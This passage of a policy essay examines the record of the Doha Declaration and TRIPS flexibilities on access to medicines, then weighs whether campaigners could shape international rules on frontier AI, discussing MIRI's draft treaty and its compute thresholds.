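Rwanda did not need its own compulsory licence because, as a least developed country, it could rely on the exemption in paragraph 7 of the Doha Declaration.

Canada told the Council that its regime had worked "efficiently, effectively and in a timely fashion" because the licensing procedure took up only about two months of the process. That count starts in July 2007 and leaves out the eight months Apotex waited for its drug to be added to Schedule 1 and the six months of Health Canada's review, both required by Canadian law. Schouten counts from December 2004 and puts the wait for the first shipment at nearly four years. She also reports that informal talks with the patent holders took more than six months.

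Canada did have a point about demand. No country asked for the tablet for a year after Health Canada approved it. The Clinton Foundation then helped Rwanda through the process.

Apotex bid $0.195 a tablet, or $146 per patient per year, when the lowest price any generic maker had publicly reported was $176, according to the Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network. The difference comes to about $630,000 for the 21,000 patients whom the full order could treat for a year. Rwanda could have bought a similar medicine elsewhere for only slightly more, without the WTO paperwork.

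The licence limited what Apotex could earn. It covered 15.6 million tablets for one country over two years, and Apotex would have had to apply again to supply another. Generic makers rely on volume to make money, but each licence allowed only a small order. Apotex said it would not go through the process again unless Canada streamlined it. A bill to do so, C-393, passed the House of Commons but died in the Senate in March 2011.

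### Why nobody repeated it

Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, count five recorded instances of the export mechanism between 2001 and 2024. Rwanda's order is the only one that anybody carried out. All five involved Canada, and the other four came to nothing as follows:

- **Imatinib for Chile, 2004.** A company called Essential Inventions wanted to export this cancer drug. It asked the patent holder, Novartis, for a licence and heard nothing, then wrote to Canada's health minister to ask how to get the drug onto Schedule 1. The minister did not answer either.
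- **Oseltamivir, 2006.** During the H5N1 bird flu outbreaks Biolyse Pharma, a Canadian company, applied to export this antiviral, sold as Tamiflu. Schouten dates the Schedule 1 listing to September 2006, seven months after the request, and says that Biolyse then went no further. Dunn and colleagues say that the request never got past the listing stage. Schouten's account looks the more reliable on this point, because it gives the date of the government's order.
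- **A COVID-19 vaccine for Bolivia, 2021.** This case accounts for two of the five, since Dunn and colleagues enter the importer and the exporter separately.

In the Bolivian case, Biolyse asked in March 2021 for a licence to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Bolivia's representative told a Canadian House of Commons committee that Bolivia had a contract for 15 million doses. But Health Canada could not review the vaccine because it was not on Schedule 1, and another witness said that Canada had refused to add it (openparliament.ca). Canada answered that it would keep seeking a consensus at the WTO, but Bolivia's representative said Bolivia could not wait for one.

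Three months before Biolyse's request, Canada had told the WTO that the export system "worked as intended". Global Affairs Canada's *WTO TRIPS Council* (2021) shows that Canada defended the system again in January against the complaint that Article 31bis was "cumbersome". *Canada's Political Choices Restrain Vaccine Equity* (2021), a paper from the South Centre, a think tank of developing-country governments, treats the contrast as a plain contradiction.

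Schouten describes an attempt that Dunn and colleagues leave out. In 2014 Teva Canada asked for three products containing the HIV drug tenofovir to be added to Schedule 1. The listing took nearly 15 months, and Teva then dropped the matter.

Canada added Schedule 1, which TRIPS does not require, so its law is partly to blame. That law cannot be the whole explanation, because other governments were free to write simpler ones, and Dunn and colleagues found no completed export from any of them. They point out that countries had easier options for most of this period. A country could buy a drug from India, where many older drugs had no patent, and needed an ordinary compulsory licence only if the drug was patented at home. The export mechanism matters only when the drug has a patent in every country able to make it. This is becoming more common, because India has had to grant patents on new medicines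 since 2005.

Many rich countries also opted out of importing under the mechanism, so they could not use it to buy medicines even in an emergency. The negotiators whom Morin and Gold interviewed had privately doubted in 2003 that the deal would work, and its record supports their doubts.

### How often governments used the flexibilities

The campaign achieved very little in practice through the export mechanism that came out of Doha. Governments made far more use of the ordinary flexibilities.

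Dunn and colleagues searched two medical databases and one legal one in May 2024 and followed up the references in the articles they found. After removing duplicates, they had 594 papers, of which 137 described a specific case. These yielded 39 cases that were missing from a database maintained by the group Medicines Law & Policy. The researchers checked each case against other sources, sometimes by asking officials, and excluded 23. They added the remaining 16 to the database, bringing its total to 199 cases between 2001 and 2024.

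In this count, an "instance" is recorded when a government announces that it intends to use a flexibility, when somebody formally asks it to, or when it does so. The 199 instances therefore include many requests that failed. Of these, 149 involve compulsory licensing, 46 the paragraph 7 exemption for least developed countries, three an exception for research, and one parallel importing. The last two figures mean little, because governments do not have to report such uses.

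| Countries | Compulsory licence instances | Executed | Not executed | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | 94 | 61 (65%) | 26 | 7 |
| High-income | 43 | 18 (42%) | 23 | 2 |
| Least developed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| WTO observers | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **149** | **91 (61%)** | **49** | **9** |

A measure counts as "executed" if the government issued the licence or otherwise put the measure into effect, even if no one then bought the medicine.

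All 46 known uses of the least-developed measure date from 2009 or earlier, and 34 of them concerned HIV drugs alone. The measure was used by 27 least developed WTO members and by five countries that were either outside the WTO or not classed as least developed. Governments have probably kept using it without saying so, since they don't have to notify anyone. The exemption now runs until 2033.

Some of the team have a stake in the subject. 't Hoen campaigned for MSF before Doha, and the listed affiliations include Medicines Law & Policy. But the raw data are public, and the team rejected more than half of the new cases it found, which suggests it was not inflating the total. Its description of the flexibilities as a "routine tool" deserves more scepticism than the count, because it fits the early years better than the recent ones.

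By Dunn and colleagues' own figures, governments have executed a smaller share of compulsory licence instances since 2016. They executed 70% of the 113 instances up to 2016, but only 12 of the 36 since then, or 33%. Excluding the nine cases still pending, the recent rate is 44%.

The total also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for failed requests. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018), which used an earlier version of the same database, found 100 compulsory licence instances up to 2016, 81 of them executed. The newer figures for the same years imply 113 instances, about 79 of them executed. Almost all the added instances were failed requests, and there may well be more to find.

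The countries using the flexibilities have changed too. High-income countries accounted for 15% of compulsory licence instances between 2005 and 2014 and 54% between 2015 and 2024. This is partly because the average in developing countries fell from its 2008 peak to about two a year as HIV licences became rare. Another reason is that patients in rich countries now ask their governments to act on drugs with a high cost per patient, such as those for cancer and cystic fibrosis. COVID-19 also contributed, as six of the 13 instances for pandemic products were in high-income countries.

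The Doha Declaration applies to every WTO member, so a German court could allow continued sales of the HIV drug raltegravir in 2016 under the same treaty article that Thailand and Brazil had relied on.

### Licences that moved prices without being issued

Patent holders sometimes cut a price or grant a voluntary licence, meaning permission for other firms to make the drug, when a government threatens to override the patent. Of the 49 compulsory licences that governments did not execute, Dunn and colleagues attribute 23 to an offer of this kind:

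- 14 ended in a price discount
- eight ended in a voluntary licence
- one ended in a donation

The remaining 26 ended in other ways, including regulatory obstacles and plain silence from the authorities.

Of the 149 instances, 114 (77%) succeeded, 91 through an executed licence and 23 through a threat that produced an offer. This is an upper estimate of how often the law helped, because a company might have lowered its price anyway and the study has no comparison group of similar drugs that nobody threatened to license. But the record also misses some threats, because a health minister can mention a compulsory licence in a price negotiation without a formal request.

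Requests that campaigners made themselves succeeded much less often than others. Civil society groups, including patient organisations, made the request in 32 instances, and governments granted three. Another eight led to a discount or donation, and seven are pending. Of the other 117 instances, which came mostly from governments, 88 (75%) were executed.

Part of that gap arises because the two sides bring different kinds of cases. 't Hoen and colleagues found that most uses up to 2016 were routine purchasing paperwork that attracted little publicity, whereas campaigners tend to file requests over expensive new drugs that a government has already declined to pay for. Five of the six cystic fibrosis cases began with such campaigns against Vertex Pharmaceuticals, which charges some rich countries hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient per year. Two of those campaigns won price discounts.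 Even so, winning a rule that lets governments act gave campaigners little power to make them use it.

### TRIPS-plus

After Doha, several rich countries, chiefly the United States and the EU, sought stronger intellectual property protection in bilateral and regional trade agreements, and none tried to reverse the declaration at the WTO. Lawyers call such terms TRIPS-plus because they go beyond what TRIPS requires. Common examples are patents that last longer than 20 years, restrictions on the grounds for compulsory licences, and data exclusivity.

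Data exclusivity can make a compulsory licence ineffective. A generic maker normally gets its copy approved by showing that it matches the original drug, whose safety the originator has already demonstrated in clinical trials. Under data exclusivity, the regulator cannot rely on those trials for a number of years. A government can therefore use a compulsory licence to override the patent and still have no approved generic to buy, unless its law also suspends the exclusivity.

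*What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* (Tenni, Moir and colleagues, 2022) reviews 91 quantitative studies published between 1995 and 2020. It concludes that TRIPS-plus rules generally go with higher prices, later availability and higher costs for patients and governments. The reviewers could not pool the results statistically because the studies measured different things in different ways. Few studies covered poor countries, where the harm would probably be greatest.

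Many of the studies of trade agreements are also forecasts. Three of them estimate what new protections would cost Canada, chiefly under its trade agreement with the EU: C$2.8 billion a year in Grootendorst and Hollis (2011), C$795 million in Lexchin (2014) and C$410 million in Beall and colleagues (2019), who also included the agreement with the United States and Mexico. The studies make different assumptions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the wide range suggests that the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

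Studies of Jordan look at what happened after its new rules took effect. The country joined the WTO and signed a trade agreement with the United States at about the same time. Malpani (2009), one of the studies in the review, found that data exclusivity prevented generic competition for 79% of the medicines that 21 multinational companies launched there between 2001 and 2006. Abbott and colleagues (2019) estimate that delayed generics cost private buyers about $18 million in 2004. Their estimate combines the effects of WTO membership and the US agreement, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the TRIPS-plus rules.

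Governments that issued or considered compulsory licences still came under pressure outside treaties, even though ministers had affirmed their right to issue them in 2001. After India issued a compulsory licence for a cancer drug in 2012, the US trade office opened a special review of the country. When Colombia considered one for imatinib in 2016, Switzerland and the United States pressed it to stop. 't Hoen and colleagues report that American officials threatened to withdraw money for Colombia's peace process. Brazil and Thailand also faced harsh reactions to their licences.

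Tenni and colleagues describe the use of the flexibilities as "limited to date". 't Hoen and colleagues argue that such descriptions rest on too few cases, because the largest earlier database had only 34 potential compulsory licences. Both can be right, because governments used the flexibilities often for HIV drugs, with the backing of donors and public opinion, and much less for medicines that earned companies large profits.

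### The COVID-19 waiver

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the Doha approach on a larger scale. On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa asked WTO members to waive TRIPS rules on patents, industrial designs, copyright and trade secrets for products used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19. Trade secrets mattered because a vaccine is hard to copy from its patent alone. A compulsory licence lets a factory use the invention but does not require the inventor to disclose the manufacturing process.

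Bolivia, Kenya, Pakistan, Zimbabwe and others soon joined as sponsors, and more than 60 countries eventually co-sponsored the proposal. In May 2021 the United States said it would support a waiver for vaccines. The EU, Switzerland and Britain still opposed the proposal, arguing that the existing flexibilities were enough. Canada also pointed to Article 31bis. The consensus rule had helped developing countries in 2001 by letting them hold up a trade round that others wanted. It now worked against them, because they were the ones who needed an agreed text.

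On 17 June 2022, more than 20 months after the proposal, ministers adopted a much narrower decision. It allowed developing countries to authorise production of COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent and to export any proportion of the output to one another. The decision waived Article 31(f) and required less paperwork than Article 31bis. It did not cover trade secrets, and it expires after five years. The worldwide shortage of doses had largely eased by the time ministers adopted it, so it came too late to help much.

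In June 2022, WTO ministers eased patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines and gave themselves six months to decide whether to do the same for tests and treatments. They missed that deadline in December 2022, and talks in the TRIPS Council ended without agreement. The WTO's ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in early 2024 closed with no extension.

The 2020 campaign was much larger than the one of 1999 to 2001 and had an American president's support for at least part of its aim, but it won less. One difference is that the drug companies' home governments were competing with everybody else for scarce vaccines, and had paid to develop some of them. Another is that the 2020 proposal would have suspended a large part of the treaty, whereas ministers in 2001 could satisfy most of the demand by agreeing on how to interpret the existing text.

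### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After the waiver fight, much of the argument moved to the World Health Organization. On 20 May 2025 its assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The agreement repeats the Doha Declaration's affirmation that WTO members may use the TRIPS flexibilities to the full. But under its main bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

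Governments left the working details of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the assembly gave negotiators another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026), written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

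Negotiators were considering two models when talks resumed in July. Under the African Group's "federated" model, countries or regions would keep control of samples and raw data, and a company would have to sign a contract with the WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases, some of them open, through shared rules. Both include binding contracts and a way to trace where material comes from, but they differ on when a company's obligations begin.

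More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025 that would attach duties from the moment of access. The EU and other industrialised countries say that applying these duties to early research would slow it down, burden small firms and encourage people to get their data elsewhere. The last point bears directly on developing countries' bargaining position, because a genetic sequence can be copied and a company may already have it. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when the talks reopened on 2 November, Pakistan answered that obtaining a sequence somewhere is not the same as lawful and traceable access. Algeria, for the African Group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience".

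Progress has been slow. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates at the September round saw their positions converging but had not agreed on basic matters such as the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. The ninth meeting, in November, also ended without a finished text. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now aim to put the annex to the assembly in May 2027. A special session could have met as early as the end of 2026, but in July negotiators already thought that unlikely.

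So, as of early December 2026, the treaty that governments wrote in response to COVID-19 binds nobody.

### How much the Declaration changed treatment

Tens of millions of people with HIV, most of them in developing countries, now take antiretroviral drugs. Nearly all use generics, as 93% already did in 2016. Campaigners often credit Doha for this, but in the same years donors began to pay for treatment, Indian factories supplied drugs that had no patent in India, and patent holders started to grant voluntary licences.

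Donors raised drug budgets while generic competition lowered the drug cost per patient, and the two effects multiply. If a budget grows tenfold while the price falls to a third, the programme can treat 30 times as many people, and that increase can't be divided into one percentage due to funding and another due to price.

The budget came mainly from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and from PEPFAR, the United States' AIDS programme for other countries. 't Hoen and colleagues write that increased funding "largely explains" the rise in the use of TRIPS flexibilities after 2003. This is strong evidence because they had campaigned for the Declaration and had good reason to credit it instead.

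Comparing HIV with other diseases also suggests that the Declaration was not enough by itself. It covers all medicines, yet up to 2016 HIV and related diseases accounted for 137 of the 176 instances in that study, and cancer for only 12. (The 176 include 32 purchases that did not rely on a flexibility.) Cancer patients had no Global Fund. If legal rights had been enough, one would expect much more licensing of cancer drugs in poor countries.

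But donors' money would have bought fewer drugs without generics, and buyers needed some assurance that they could import them. In the late 1990s patent holders threatened to sue agencies that supplied generic HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa. The Declaration gave those agencies a legal response to such threats. The Global Fund told recipients to seek the lowest price for quality-assured drugs and encouraged them to use the flexibilities "interpreted in the Doha Declaration", and the World Bank published advice on how to do so. By 2008 generics made up 95% of donor-funded HIV drugs by volume.

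It is less certain how many of those purchases depended on the Declaration. Most of the drugs came from India, where they were not patented, and some importing countries had no patents on them either. In 26 cases a government told its supplier that no relevant patent existed, and in 22 of these it was wrong. Those governments bought generics without invoking any flexibility. This could mean that the Declaration was unnecessary, or that after Doha few companies wanted to sue over AIDS drugs. The second explanation seems more likely, since companies had sued South Africa only a few years before, but we can't tell from the purchase records alone.

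Voluntary licences then replaced much of the use of compulsory licences. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010 with support from the health agency Unitaid, negotiates licences with patent holders and passes them to generic makers, which can supply a set list of developing countries. It began with HIV drugs, added hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 2015 and expanded to all patented essential medicines in 2018. By the end of 2017 its HIV licences covered 87% to 91% of adults and 99% of children with HIV in developing countries. A country on the list has little reason to issue a compulsory licence, which explains much of the fall in compulsory licensing of HIV drugs after 2008.

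Companies often granted these voluntary licences in response to threats of compulsory licensing, according to 't Hoen and colleagues. The Pool's licences often leave out upper-middle-income countries, but such a country can issue a compulsory licence, as Colombia did in 2023 for the HIV drug dolutegravir. A generic maker holding a licence from the Pool may then supply that country. The Pool has had much less success with cancer and other chronic diseases, where companies are reluctant to license. It obtained its first licence in that field, for the leukaemia drug nilotinib, only in 2022.

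On this evidence, funding did the most to raise the number of people on treatment. The Declaration contributed most between about 2003 and 2008, when it gave governments and suppliers the confidence to buy cheaper generics where patents might have stopped them, so the same money could treat more people. After that, its influence was mostly indirect, as companies chose to license their drugs voluntarily rather than risk compulsory licences.

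In 2025, the United States announced a halt to PEPFAR's funding, then a limited exemption for some HIV services. The affected clinics still had the right to buy generics, which governments had affirmed at Doha, but they could no longer be sure of having the money to pay for them.

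## The view that campaigners can do the same for AI

Optimists about AI campaigning take more from how the Doha Declaration came about than from what it later did for patients. Groups with no seat at the WTO helped to get a text past the United States and the drug industry, and optimists think AI safety groups can do something similar. The scholars whose work supports them studied campaigns on subjects such as human rights, landmines and patents, and were not writing about AI. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

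1. Weak actors can win by reframing an issue, because officials who will defend a policy under one description may be unable to defend it under another.
2. Negotiators lack information, and they give access to outsiders who supply it.
3. Sponsor states will carry the outsiders' text into the negotiations as their own.
4. Shame and cost can move powerful governments and companies that arguments have not persuaded.

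Optimists conclude that safety groups, which can do all of this over frontier AI, can change the international rules on it.

### Reframing the issue

In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink explained how activists with little power of their own can change what governments do. A group whose government ignores it passes information to allies abroad, who get their own governments or an international body to press the first government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. Activist networks also use symbols, link their cause to things the target values, such as money, trade or prestige, and hold governments to their past promises. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* credits such groups with policy changes at the World Bank and with persuading states to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines.

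It is less obvious why this should work against a rich industry. Public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, predicts that a small group with a lot at stake will out-organise a large one whose members each have little at stake. On that theory, a movement against strong patents should hardly have existed. *The Access to Knowledge Mobilization and the New Politics of Intellectual Property* (Kapczynski, 2008) explains why AIDS activists, farmers and free-software programmers still came to see themselves as allies. Kapczynski argues that people have to work out what their interests are before they can act on them. From a shared way of describing the problem, or frame, they learn who is on their side and how to justify what they want. The programmers, backed by companies that had invested in open-source software, helped stop an EU law on software patents. Kapczynski had done advocacy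 work with some of these groups, so her account is sympathetic to them.

Industry can reframe issues too. In a 2004 article, Susan Sell and Aseem Prakash compared the business and activist networks that fought over intellectual property. Business had framed the issue as piracy before the health campaigners had a frame of their own. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) cites the article as showing that the campaigners were as calculating as the companies. Kapczynski adds that a successful frame can help opponents organise against it.

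AI campaigners want governments to ask whether anyone can control the most capable systems, rather than which country will build them first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes this case most bluntly. In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They argue that governments already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

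A sceptic can answer that in 2001 people were dying of AIDS and a cheap treatment existed, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast that many officials doubt. Optimists reply that the AI break-ins of 2026 actually happened, and that the September call for mandatory testing soon followed. The timing suggests, though, that the incidents did more than the arguments to bring about that call.

### Trading information for access

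Tallberg and colleagues also carried out one of the few large statistical studies of what gives outside groups influence. They think of influence as the result of a trade. Officials in international organisations need expertise and information about what affected people want. Outside groups have both, and want access to policymaking in return. Officials cannot fully check what they are told, so their decisions shift somewhat towards the groups' aims.

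To test this, the researchers approached 900 organisations between December 2011 and July 2012 and received 423 completed questionnaires. The organisations worked with five international bodies and included some business associations. Respondents rated their own impact on policy from 1 to 10 and reported how often they supplied information, how much access they had, how many staff they employed and how they campaigned. The table shows how much higher an average organisation would rate its impact at the top of the information or access scale than at the bottom.

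| Body | Replies analysed | Effect of supplying information | Effect of access | Effect of mobilising public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN central bodies | 173 | +2.3 points | +1.6 points | None found |
| UN Environment Programme | 55 | No robust direct effect, but more access | +3.3 points | No robust effect |
| African Union, Council of Europe and Organization of American States | 57 | None found | +3.6 points | Slightly negative |

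Access mattered everywhere, and staff numbers made no consistent difference, which is encouraging for small groups. But the organisations were judging their own influence, and a single survey cannot show whether access produced influence or influential groups got more access. The researchers also interviewed 19 UN and government officials, who mostly said expertise, knowledge of stakeholders' views and informal contacts were what counted.

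Matthews (2007), in *The Role of International NGOs in the Intellectual Property Policy-Making and Norm-Setting*, shows how this exchange worked over patents. He and a colleague held more than 60 interviews with campaigners, developing-country officials and staff of international organisations. Delegates from smaller countries often covered every trade subject and got little help from their capitals. When they arrived in Geneva, many got their main introduction to patent issues from seminars run by outside groups. The groups earned trust by being there every day, and developing countries usually consulted them when preparing proposals.

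Delegates did not always follow the groups' advice, and they ignored it in the talks on medicines exports that followed Doha. Some complained that the groups gave one-sided answers or spent their time on larger delegations.

Diplomats who cover AI are probably in a similar position to those trade delegates, since few foreign ministries employ people who can assess a frontier model. One difficulty is that AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they brief governments too. But drug companies also knew more about their products, and Matthews found that delegates used campaigners as a counterweight to industry. A harder problem is that information seemed to count for less in the three regional bodies. Tallberg and colleagues suggest this may be because groups there worked more on human rights and security, where states guard their control closely. The same could apply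 to frontier AI, which governments increasingly treat as a security matter.

### Finding sponsor states

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* gave the standard account of how a new norm spreads among governments. Committed individuals and groups first persuade a few governments, which then try to persuade others. Once enough have adopted the norm, the rest follow quickly, often because they want to be seen as respectable members of the international community. Eventually people take the norm for granted.

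Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely came before about a third of all states had adopted the standard. In their example, landmines, about 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64 states, and 20 supported the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. By this measure, AI safety campaigners are still persuading the first governments.

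The two scholars also said that some states matter more than others, because the aim fails without them. This is the main weakness of the comparison with Doha. Zimbabwe and its allies wanted a freedom they could use themselves, but a limit on frontier AI does little unless the countries where companies train the models accept it. Optimists answer that sponsors do not need to build AI to propose a text, just as most of the African Group had little drug industry when it proposed one at Doha. They also expect reluctant states to find it harder to stay out as others join. The landmines treaty only partly supports this, since the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

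### Applying shame and cost

The medicines campaign drew its leverage from shame, as in the protests at Al Gore's rallies, and from the threat to the new trade round. AI campaigners have plenty of material for holding people to their own words. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. They also quote a 2015 post in which Sam Altman of OpenAI called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Campaigners can ask governments to negotiate the agreement that the companies say they lack.

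The survey evidence gives this premise little support. Groups that mobilised public opinion reported no more influence than others at the UN, and slightly less in the regional bodies. Optimists can fairly reply that the survey did not test their claim, because it asked about influence inside international organisations, whereas the protests of 1999 acted on an American election campaign.

Public pressure also depends on people being free to organise. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) notes that 130 countries restrict civil society groups' access to foreign funding. If campaigners can embarrass only some of the governments in an AI race, the others gain by refusing limits. Supporters of a treaty reply that this is why they want limits that bind every competitor at once.

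### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most direct attempt to start such a process was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The organisers included CeSIA, the French group that later said the Paris Call was too weak. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations signed. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced bans on certain AI behaviours and uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human approval.

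A short list of prohibitions is easier to negotiate, because governments can agree on the worst cases without settling how far AI development should go. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement that the call asked for. Guterres's proposed timetable for a framework runs to November 2027. His request and the September call resemble parts of what the Red Lines signatories wanted, but the resemblance does not prove that the signatories influenced either one.

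### A treaty drafted by outsiders

Other outsiders have written their own treaties. In 2005, intellectual property activists drafted a model Access to Knowledge Treaty, which Kapczynski describes as more of a campaign platform than a finished proposal. Governments never adopted it, but the wider campaign led the World Intellectual Property Organization to set up a committee on development. Many observers also credit the campaign with derailing a patent treaty that the United States and the EU wanted.

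MIRI's draft of November 2025 is much more detailed, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. It would stop the development of artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They say governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the draft, and they offer it as a goal to build towards.

**Thresholds.** Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the draft limits the amount of computation instead:

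| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless a new technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Above 10^23, when further training a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

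The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk". Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit in December 2026 would match one that used about 4.3 × 10^24 operations in August 2025, more than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the technical body adjust the limits, and would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting computation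 alone would not stop progress.

To allow verification, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of 16 could reach 10^22 operations, enough to train a small model, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the 10^24 operations of a banned one.

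Inspectors would check what the declared chips were doing, with the help of cameras and measurements of power use, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their plan relies partly on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum, and on inspections of suspected sites with 24 hours' notice.

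Such an inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although both would also keep watch through their own intelligence services. The council would also decide on amendments, so a country in Zimbabwe's position in 2001 could suggest a change but not vote on it. The draft therefore does without the kind of broad coalition that won at Doha. Scher and colleagues justify this by pointing to the two countries' lead in AI, and they expect most other countries to follow them.

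The treaty would have no end date. A party could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could sabotage or bomb the facilities of any country that tried to build superintelligence, including one that had left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties on a departing country go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. They suggest grounds for lifting the limits, such as years of proven success in making AI systems safe, but leave the details open.

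Finke's paper for a July 2026 workshop starts from that gap. None of the eight treaty regimes Finke examined, most of them on arms control or the environment, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke's proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before any cuts. Under the proposal, the limits on AI would apply from the start, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out when it would be safe to relax them. If the parties then rejected its conditions, they could agree to extend the limits for two years or let them end. That seems to give a government that wants the limits gone a reason to reject any conditions. Finke suggests that the treaty could require the agreement of only some of the parties.

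Finke would also let a country leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took four months. Signatories could then respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. A shorter notice period and an end date would make the treaty easier to sign, but also easier to abandon. Both proposals would let a country leave because of "extraordinary events", the ground on which the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

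## The view that powerful states and companies decide

MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China the first seats on its executive council. Sceptics about civil society think any serious AI agreement would work like that in practice, however many countries signed it. They accept that campaigners helped win a declaration at Doha, but point out that companies had shaped the treaty it interprets and that powerful governments later worked around the declaration. Sceptics expect companies and powerful governments to have more control over AI than they had over medicines.

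### The companies behind TRIPS

Until 1991 Chile granted no patents on medicines. When its government proposed a law to allow them, the association of American drug manufacturers, which wanted 25 years of protection, rejected the draft as inadequate. Chile rewrote the law with a 15-year term, and the association said it was satisfied. Sell (2003), in *Private Power, Public Law*, presents this as a preview of how a smaller group of American companies changed patent law in most of the world.

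The Intellectual Property Committee was a group of about a dozen chief executives. In 1986 their companies included Pfizer, Merck, Bristol-Myers, IBM, General Motors and CBS. Owners of intellectual property had recently failed twice to get stronger international rules. Makers of luxury brands had proposed an agreement against counterfeits too late in the trade round that ended in 1979, and talks on revising the Paris Convention had broken down by 1985. Trade agreements appealed to the companies because a country that broke one could face sanctions.

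Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, reports that Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, complained to them in 1986 that industry in Canada, Europe and Japan was not asking for such rules, and that there would be no deal without their governments. The committee therefore recruited its counterparts in Europe and Japan. Together they drafted a proposal based on the laws that rich countries already had, and in 1988 they gave it to the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. TRIPS, adopted in 1994, gave them most of what they wanted.

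Sell credits the companies' expertise, concrete draft and skill at framing, as well as their wealth. American judges had thought of patents as monopolies for much of the twentieth century, but the companies persuaded officials that protecting patents was part of free trade. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a prominent free trader, complained, however, that the WTO had become a "royalty collection agency". Safety campaigners hope to use the same methods, but the companies were lobbying the government with the most power over trade, through an official advisory committee that gave business regular access. Sell remarks that the companies' efforts would have made little difference if they had been based in Burma.

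Wealth and access did not guarantee success, however. In the same trade round, Pfizer also helped lead a push for strong rules on foreign investment, and the resulting agreement disappointed the companies. Sell quotes the political scientist Cornelia Woll, who found in another field that business seemed to win when the government already wanted something similar. This is little comfort to campaigners, because it suggests that the wishes of powerful governments matter even more.

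### Powerful states choose the forum

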